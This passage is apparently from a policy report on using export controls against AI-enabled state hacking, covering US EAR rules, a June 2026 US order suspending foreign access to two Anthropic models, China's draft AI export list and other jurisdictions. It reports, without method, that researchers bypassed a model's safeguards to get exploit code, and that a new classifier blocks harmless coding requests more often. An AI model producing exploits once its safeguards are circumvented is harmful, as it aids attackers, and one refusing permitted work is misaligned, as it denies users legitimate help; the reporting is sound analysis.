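In July 2024, BIS proposed a remedy in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). It would have widened the rules on military and intelligence users to cover civilian intelligence services and organisations that work on their behalf. The second group fits a contractor like i-Soon well. BIS's published overview of the end-use rules still describes the narrower version.

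### Support from Americans

Section 744.6 restricts "U.S. persons", a term that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. In January 2021 BIS extended the section to cover support for military intelligence in China, Russia and other specified countries. Support includes sending an item from one foreign country to another, even if the EAR do not cover it. It also includes performing a contract, service or job that the person knows may assist a military-intelligence user.

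This makes section 744.6 the only part of the sequence that can apply to work on a published or foreign model. An American engineer who helped a PLA intelligence unit install DeepSeek would need a licence, although nobody needs one to download the model. But the section uses the same definition of military intelligence as section 744.22, so it would not apply if the engineer did the same work for the Ministry of State Security.

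### Four test transfers

#### Closed weights sent to a foreign subsidiary

An American developer sends the weights of its best unreleased model to a subsidiary in Ireland, which will run the model for European customers. The transfer is an export even though the developer owns the subsidiary.

The developer could store an encrypted copy of the weights in Ireland without this counting as an export, provided that the encryption met federal standards and nobody else had the means to decrypt it. But the subsidiary needs to decrypt the weights to run the model. If transferring the weights required a licence, the developer would also need one before knowingly sending a password or key that released them.

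This transfer requires no licence. The weights are American and unpublished, but they are not on the control list, and the subsidiary is neither a listed party nor a military user. Under ECCN 4E091, the developer would have needed a licence or a licence exception.

If the subsidiary employs citizens of other countries, showing them the weights can count as a re-export to those countries, but this rarely requires a licence for an EAR99 item.

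It would be more worrying if the subsidiary sold a copy to a small Chinese technology company that is not on the Entity List. This sale would be a re-export, and it would need no licence unless the subsidiary knew that the buyer was acting for a listed party or for military intelligence. A convincing front company could therefore buy the weights without its supplier breaking the law. Developers guard their best weights because they are worth a great deal of money, and at present this protects the weights better than the control list does.

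#### A tuning service for a listed contractor

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese hacking contractor hires an American company to adapt a model to its work. The contractor is on the Entity List, and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR. Whether United States export law allows the transfer depends on what the American company hands over.

If the company sends the contractor a tuned copy of an unpublished American model, it needs a licence. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, whether it needs one is less certain. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the November 2026 rule narrowed but did not overturn BIS's earlier view that remote access is not an export.

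Even then, the company would probably also send advice, training methods or test results. These can themselves count as technology, and unpublished technology from the United States cannot go to the contractor without a licence. Instructions for developing software that defeats a computer's protections may also fall under ECCN 4E001.c, which would require a licence even if the contractor were not listed.

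The model's answers raise the same problem. Just Security argues that an answer can be controlled technology, and that the company providing the model is probably the exporter. An answer written for one user does not count as published just because the public can use the model. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four leading American developers all produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data about weapons. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests are better evidence of what the law covers than of how dangerous the answers are. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if a customer tricked its model.

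Now suppose the American company sends two engineers to China to tune a published Chinese model on the contractor's computers. The Entity List restricts items, and the model is not an item under the EAR, so the listing would not stop the job if the engineers brought no American technology with them. Section 744.6 would stop it if they knew the work might assist PLA intelligence, but not if the contractor's only client was the Ministry of State Security. In practice, engineers hired for their expertise would find it hard not to share unpublished technology, so an official should ask what they taught the contractor as well as what they installed.

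#### Weights posted publicly

If an American developer posts a model's weights on a public site and a PLA intelligence unit downloads them, the developer has not broken the EAR. The weights count as published, so the Entity List and section 744.22 do not apply, however well the model can hack.

The result would be different if the developer had sent the unit a private copy that morning, because the weights were not yet published. Even after the release, section 744.6 would require a licence for the developer's staff to answer the unit's technical questions if they knew who was asking.

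BIS cannot take enforcement action over the public download itself, so an investigator with a case like this should look for contact between the developer and the unit, and for copies that left the company before the release date.

#### A Chinese model sold to a Chinese intelligence unit

A Beijing developer sells an unreleased model to a hacking unit of the Ministry of State Security. The developer trained the model in China and delivers it there, and no American takes part. The model is not of American origin and contains no controlled American software, so it is not subject to the EAR. The buyer's intelligence role does not change this, because section 744.21 applies only to items subject to the EAR.

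Until November 2026, the sale could have required an American licence if the Beijing developer had trained the model on advanced chips subject to the EAR. The companion provision to ECCN 4E091 covered large closed models that foreign companies had trained on such chips, wherever the weights were going. BIS never enforced the provision, and without ECCN 4E091 it no longer covers any weights.

An official might still try to use the foreign-direct-product rules attached to certain Entity List entries. These rules cover foreign-made items from plants whose essential equipment derives from particular American technology. BIS treated a data centre as that kind of plant when it wrote the provision on weights, so it could argue that a model trained on such equipment is the plant's product. This would be a new interpretation, and it would work only if a party to the sale was listed under one of those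 entries.

Even if the argument succeeded, neither side would have much reason to obey the resulting licence requirement. BIS could put the developer on the Entity List, which would make it harder for the developer to buy American goods and technology. Section 744.6 would also not apply to an American citizen on the developer's staff who helped with the sale, because the Ministry of State Security is a civilian service.

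## Ordering a company to cut off foreign users: the June 2026 case

In June 2026 the United States used export law to stop foreigners from using two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is the only publicly known case of its kind. The models were versions of the same underlying system. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. Three days after Fable 5's release, nobody outside the company could use either model.

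### Eighteen days of controls

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

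Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The term therefore included some of Anthropic's staff in California. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

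Access came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence no longer needed for approved organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is back |

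The letter of 26 June covered the organisations listed in its annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

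In return for the full withdrawal on 30 June, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them without waiting for the government to raise them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The reporting commitment is the most useful for stopping hackers, since the evidence is mostly in Anthropic's logs.

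Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define what counts as a failure or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail about the company's side of the agreement. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share its threat reports with the government before publication.

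### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and who refused to cooperate.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the problem, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. He said that Anthropic refused and that the export control was a last resort. He described the bypass as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government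 standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. By the end of June, Anthropic had tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

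Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in the report, but the comparison didn't cover what else Fable 5 would do once someone had got past its safeguards, which may have worried the government. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The government has not published a technical case to the contrary.

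A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 to its partners with fewer safeguards, so the main danger there was that a partner would pass on access. Semafor reported that American officials were concerned about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another report, based on a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If true, that would be a better reason for an export control than the Amazon findings.

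Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. The choice of target therefore looks political, but that doesn't show that the security concern was invented.

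### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions: section 744.22 of the EAR, on military intelligence, and a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. For the order to bar ordinary foreign users, the government's argument has to succeed at four steps:

1. The model is technology that the EAR cover.
2. Answering a prompt releases that technology.
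3. Releasing it to a foreign person is an export.
4. A risk from military intelligence in a few named countries justifies a ban on all foreigners.

#### The model as technology

The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, a definition that probably covers model weights. An is-informed letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need to rely on ECCN 4E091.

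But the letter named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown describes as new. The firm also notes that Commerce did not identify any item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weak, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy. If Commerce meant the weights, it was probably right on this step.

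#### Whether an answer releases the model

The second step is much harder for the government. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the model's design or its source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that a release has to reveal the technology. Under that rule, theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and even a brief look at an item may not be one. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software support the same reading.

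Commerce's best reply is that if a rival can reproduce the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then giving access amounts to slowly releasing the model. It would be awkward for Anthropic to deny this, because it has often warned that Chinese developers were extracting abilities from its models.

The essay answers by comparing model access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. On this reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model should not make access to it a release.

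Distillation is more than a theoretical possibility. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers had collected answers through fraudulent accounts. But distillation takes a massive number of questions, and no single answer conveys the model. The risk would therefore justify limits on bulk use better than a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory the government could use, which treats the model's answer, rather than the model itself, as the controlled technology. The answer clearly reaches the user, so this theory avoids the problem of release. It also fits the danger, since a hacker wants a working exploit and has little use for the model's architecture.

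The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce did not use this theory. The letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Answers that nobody has requested are also only potentially available. Rozenshtein accepts that a blanket ban would also require showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from foreigners, which the two sides disputed. The theory is therefore a good basis for controlling some answers but a poor one for switching off a service used mostly for harmless work.

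The order's quoted wording also leaves unclear whether it covered remote use. In the sentence that Bloomberg quoted, Lutnick required a licence for exports and transfers "of the Mythos or Fable models" and did not mention prompts or remote access. If answering a prompt does not export or transfer the model, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers without breaking that requirement. The second letter suggests that Commerce disagreed, because it removed a licence requirement for approved organisations' foreign employees, who would normally use the model without receiving a copy. No sensible company would have relied on the narrower reading with 90 minutes to decide and criminal penalties for being wrong.

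#### Release to foreign persons

If there was a release, the third step is fairly secure, because the deemed-export rule covers foreign persons inside the United States. The Harvard essay finds that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's power to define exports this way.

The case for the order was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because they do see the technology. Rozenshtein warns that locking them out could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign persons.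 A compliance lead should therefore check immigration status rather than birthplace.

Customers could face the same problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warns that if a business has built a controlled model into its internal tools or agents, its foreign employees might use the model without opening an account with the provider.

#### From military intelligence to every foreigner

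Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person. Is-informed letters to chip companies have usually dealt with particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

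The government's best defence of a worldwide rule is that hackers hide their location. GTG-1002 used Claude although Anthropic does not offer it in China, and a ban covering only accounts registered in China would miss an operator who registered in Singapore. But a worldwide ban on foreigners would also miss an operator who used a false American identity or a key stolen from an American customer. Diversion is a real risk in all these cases, and it has little to do with the nationality listed on the account.

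Section 744.22 is also a poor match for the most likely Chinese users, since it does not cover the Ministry of State Security.

The power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies fits a worldwide restriction better, because it does not depend on military intelligence in named countries, but it requires an interagency and public-notice process. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed that process before it identified the models as an emerging technology. In the same letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether freely downloadable models had the same abilities.

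According to the Harvard essay, sanctions law would be an even weaker basis for this order, although the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. The statute behind those sanctions prohibits controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

The order was therefore probably lawful as applied to copies of the weights and staff who handle them, if Commerce followed the required procedure. Its application to ordinary users was doubtful at the second and fourth steps.

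### The lawsuit, the bill and the executive order

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable's answers were informational materials. The company dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not rule on whether hosted access is an export.

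Congress could answer the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill's existence as evidence that BIS lacks the power now. This is reasonable but modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

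If the bill became law, it would largely fix the second step of the government's argument, because BIS could require a licence for a foreign user without showing that an answer reveals the model. The bill alone would not justify barring everyone else because of a danger from a few military-intelligence services. For now, Wiley reads the November 2026 rule as leaving BIS's older view of remote access partly in place. A compliance lead should therefore treat a BIS letter about hosted access as a serious legal risk, but not assume that every foreign customer of a hosted model already needs a licence.

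On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that meet a classified threshold. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials had about 60 days to work out the details.

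The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that such a system is really voluntary when the government can follow it with an export control. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect the company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which also gives officials access to models but sets out their powers in a published law.

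On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked for the limit and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal. A request creates no licence requirement, although Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this one as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. No later is-informed letter to OpenAI or any other AI developer is publicly known, but BIS sends these letters privately, so outsiders cannot rule one out.

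### What the order cost and whom it hindered

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning or a contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some companies had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. The order was first eased on 26 June, for American institutions. Allied defenders could not know when, or whether, they would regain access.

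Some of them may have waited longer than 18 days for Mythos 5. When the licence requirement ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to the approved American organisations and was still discussing other domestic and foreign partners with the government. The next day, the company announced in an update that access was back, but it did not mention those partners.

The order probably did limited direct damage to allied defence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, and Anthropic kept its other models running. Fable 5 was designed to refuse many security tasks. Mythos 5 was the greater loss for defenders, but few organisations had access to it. Nobody has published a case of an allied defender failing to stop an intrusion because of the order.

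The damage to trust may last longer. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. For years the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Most countries would find a frontier model harder to replace, so many would probably choose a downloadable model instead. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese.

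Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and marketed it as available without borders. They also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. The order gave Zhipu a good sales argument, but it caused neither the development of GLM-5.2, which must have started earlier, nor the rise on OpenRouter, which began in late 2024.

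There is much less evidence that the order had a benefit. The government has not identified a state hacking group that lost access, and the report that a China-linked group had access to Mythos remains unconfirmed. If the group did have access, Anthropic could have closed its accounts, or the South Korean partner's, without cutting off everyone else. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found state hackers using its weaker models, which the order had left available. A group that wanted only what the Amazon researchers had obtained could have used Kimi K2.7.

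The new classifier is the clearest security gain, and Anthropic kept using it after the controls ended. How far the order was responsible for it depends on whose account of the days before 12 June is right. If Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, as Sacks says, the order may have forced it to act. If the company would have fixed it anyway, the government could have had the same classifier without interrupting anyone's work.

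A future order might be less disruptive for Americans. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June letter to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. With reliable records, it could exclude only foreign users. But a Canadian hospital's security team that reported its nationality truthfully would lose access, while a hacking unit using a stolen American identity could keep it.

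## Checking the rules where the developer is based

American export law rarely applies to a model that a foreign company trained and sells outside the United States. To check whether such a transfer was legal, an official has to look up the law of the developer's country. For the strongest open-weight models, that is usually Chinese law.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as one of the three main lists of the country's controlled exports. In 2020 the government added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app to an American buyer.

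On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The formal notice is *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in answers published the same day that the ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

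Two of the additions directly concern hacking. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it. The Russian group GTG-20006 used AI agents to rewrite its malware in a similar way. The ministries would restrict rather than prohibit exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which makes sense because defenders also need to find flaws.

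The draft also restricts large models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, lists three tests, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

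The first test uses the same number as the American control that BIS removed in November. The third is more unusual, because the control can stop applying to a model that hasn't changed, once enough rival models overtake it.

None of the three tests measures hacking ability. Further training, like Zhipu's on GLM-5.3, can make a model much better at hacking without adding to its size. A small model that a contractor had tuned for attacks could meet none of the three tests, and would then need a licence only under a more specific entry, such as the one on vulnerability discovery. The draft's thresholds for advanced agents include at least 60 agents working at once, but the intruders who copied personnel records from Taiwanese government systems in July used no more than eight.

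#### What already applies

The list is a draft, but companies already have to register. Since 16 October, anyone who exports a technology in the annex has had to register with MOFCOM first, even if the export was already under way. Under the announcement, a company must register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, where it owns the technology;
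- receives a notice from MOFCOM that tells it to register.

The company has to identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. Registration is not a licence, so for now the announcement does not stop a company from exporting even the technologies on the proposed prohibited list, though other Chinese laws might. The criminal code, for example, punishes people who supply tools made for breaking into computers.

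On 23 October, the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, some of them already public, with China's Ministry of Commerce (Yicai, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). Foreign investigators cannot see what MiniMax filed, but they now know that a record exists and that the ministry holds it.

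The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. No final list is publicly known, so a compliance lead should treat the bans and licence requirements as proposals and check MOFCOM's website before relying on either.

#### Case by case

According to MOFCOM's spokesperson, the test in each case is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table applies that test to the ways a restricted model could reach a user.

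| What the developer does | Treatment once the list is final |
|---|---|
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Export that needs a licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export that may qualify for automatic licensing |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export that qualifies for automatic licensing |
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on model exports |
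| Supplies a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a customer inside China | Not an export |

Under automatic licensing, a company can in effect export as soon as it reports the export. Beijing would therefore seldom block an open-weight release, but it would learn of each one in advance and could tighten the licensing later. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant at Sinolytics, a Berlin firm, who points out that an export control is usually not a ban.

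The Chinese draft's treatment of hosted access resembles BIS's older view that using a model remotely is not an export. A hacking unit's use of an ordinary account on a foreign AI service therefore falls outside the draft and, in most cases, outside American export law. The Chinese exclusion for hosted access applies to restricted models, but the spokesperson did not extend it to prohibited technology, so a company that sold malware generation through an API could not safely rely on it.

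The draft would probably not have prevented any of the documented attacks that used Chinese models. The Russian malware that called Qwen relied on published weights, and the South Korean bank attacker apparently relied on resold hosted access and a public tool.

The draft could stop a Chinese developer from privately installing an unreleased model for a Russian or Iranian intelligence service. But Beijing would decide whether to license the transfer, and its interests may differ from those of the countries the service attacks. The spokesperson has already promised to ease exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

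### Supply to China's own services

An export rule does not govern what a developer supplies to its own government at home. If Zhipu gave the PLA's Cyberspace Force an unreleased model in Beijing, nothing would leave China, so neither the licence requirement nor the registration duty would apply. Announcement No. 48 would therefore not prohibit any transfer through the suspected channel between them.

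The draft even implies that Chinese companies supply the state with specialised AI. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that the ministries would prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, describes the same ban in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would stop foreign buyers from getting those agents but leave Chinese agencies free to use them.

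The government's stated reasons fit this reading. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's concern that attackers could use AI-written malicious code against sensitive systems and get past national defences. The spokesperson named "non-state actors or malicious entities" as the danger. Beijing presumably does not count a contractor that hacks foreign ministries for the Ministry of State Security as either.

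China's 2023 measures on generative AI include a rule on misuse that many countries lack. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must act against users who break the law, keep records and report the users to the authorities. This would help against ordinary criminals, but if the user is a state contractor, the company would be reporting the hacking to the government that may have ordered it. Chinese law also requires the company to cooperate with intelligence work.

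If Beijing began refusing export licences for China's best models, Chinese state hackers could gain an advantage, because they would keep their access while foreign defenders could no longer download the models to study what they can do. Officials should therefore not count a tighter Chinese export rule as a safeguard against Chinese state hacking, though it could make Chinese models harder for other countries' hackers to get.

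### Europe, Britain and two data-centre hubs

#### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and making it available electronically to someone outside. A French developer that let a client in Dubai download private weights would be exporting them.

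The developer would seldom need an export licence, because the EU's control list has no entry for model weights. The list does include the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. It exempts software in the public domain, so open-weight models can be exported from Europe as freely as from the United States.

The regulation's end-use rules are poorly suited to hacking. Article 4 can require a licence for an unlisted item with a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. But like the American rule on military intelligence, it ties military end use to making and maintaining weapons, so it doesn't cover most espionage.

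Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. i-Soon sought business from the police in Xinjiang, so if a European company wanted to sell it a tool for secretly reading people's messages, the company's national authority could require a licence. A general-purpose model would probably not be covered, because the regulation limits cyber-surveillance items to those specially designed for covert surveillance.

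Article 9 lets individual member states control unlisted items on grounds of public security, so France could require licences for unpublished weights without waiting for the other 26 members. EU sanctions are also stricter than EU export law. A package adopted in October 2025 barred European companies from providing AI services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. The ban also covers hosted access, though a front company registered in a third country could still get round it.

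The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as a severe disruption of critical infrastructure. A quiet theft of email might not count. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU leaves intelligence services to its member states. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the country's leading developer. The purchase is open and ordinary, but EU export law would not apply to a domestic sale like this even if the user were a hacking unit.

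#### The United Kingdom

Britain kept most of the EU's earlier export rules after leaving the bloc. Its control list has no entry for model weights either, but its end-use control is now much better suited to preventing hacking. In 2022 the government extended this control to unlisted goods, software and technology intended for the armed forces, police or security forces of an embargoed country, or for organisations acting on their behalf. The government also added China to the countries covered.

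Suppose a London company plans to send unpublished weights to a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. The British wording is broad enough to cover a civilian security service and its contractor, unlike the American rule on military intelligence. But the company needs a licence only if the government tells it to get one, so the control depends on officials learning of the transfer in advance.

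Under British law, a judge must approve many of the intelligence agencies' hacking warrants. This limits how an agency may use a model against a target, but it does not require an independent check before the agency buys the model.

#### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore hosts many data centres and the regional offices of American and Chinese technology companies. Its export law broadly follows the Wassenaar and EU lists and covers electronic transfers of technology. However, its rule for unlisted items concerns weapons of mass destruction and does not cover hacking.

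Chinese companies can also lawfully get around restrictions through subsidiaries in Singapore. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely having ties to the PLA, but that list mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Nothing in the report suggests that the subsidiaries used the services for hacking. A state contractor could set up a similar subsidiary, and one with an obscure name would attract less attention than Alibaba's.

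The United Arab Emirates has its own AI developers and is building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. Its export law focuses on weapons proliferation. There is little separation between developers and the security services, since the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs the leading AI company, G42.

The country has also hired hackers from abroad. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped it hack activists and foreign governments, in an operation called Project Raven. Three of them agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle American charges. The United States could act because the case involved its own citizens and its controls on defence services. It would have had much less power over an Emirati engineer who did the same work with a local model.

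The table sets these places against the four gaps that make a jurisdiction "less regulated" for this purpose.

| Jurisdiction | Control on weights | Check on end use | Duty to report misuse | Barrier between developer and security services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Proposed for large models | Narrow; concerns China's own security, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism | Yes, for public services in China | None that is independent |
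| European Union | None | Weapons and repression; much wider for Russia under sanctions | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | Left to member states |
| United Kingdom | None | Security forces of embargoed countries, if the government informs the exporter | None specific to AI | Checks on hacking operations, but not on buying a model |
| Singapore | None | Weapons of mass destruction | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
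| United Arab Emirates | None | Mainly weapons proliferation | None specific to AI | Weak |

If China adopted the draft, it would be the only one of the five with a control on model weights. It would still be the most worrying source for state hackers, because it combines leading developers with large hacking services and has no independent check between the two. This is a good reason to assess the four gaps separately instead of adding them into a single score.

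### What the spyware trade shows

Governments have already tried to control the sale of commercial spyware, which states buy to secretly read targets' phones. The companies that sell it have often moved when a government tightened its rules. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to avoid restrictions in any one country. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers once it faced export controls. Founders and staff also tend to reappear at new companies after their old ones attract scrutiny.

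#### Listings and visa bans

In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli vendors NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List. It added companies from the Intellexa group in 2023. In 2024 it announced visa restrictions on people involved in misusing spyware and soon applied them to 13 people. The Treasury also sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, that year.

These measures had mixed results. NSO had severe financial trouble after its listing, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. BIS listed Sandvine, a network company, in February 2024 because governments had used its products for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries, and BIS removed it from the list that October. But Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still using new exploits despite the sanctions. Later that month the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people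 it had linked to Intellexa.

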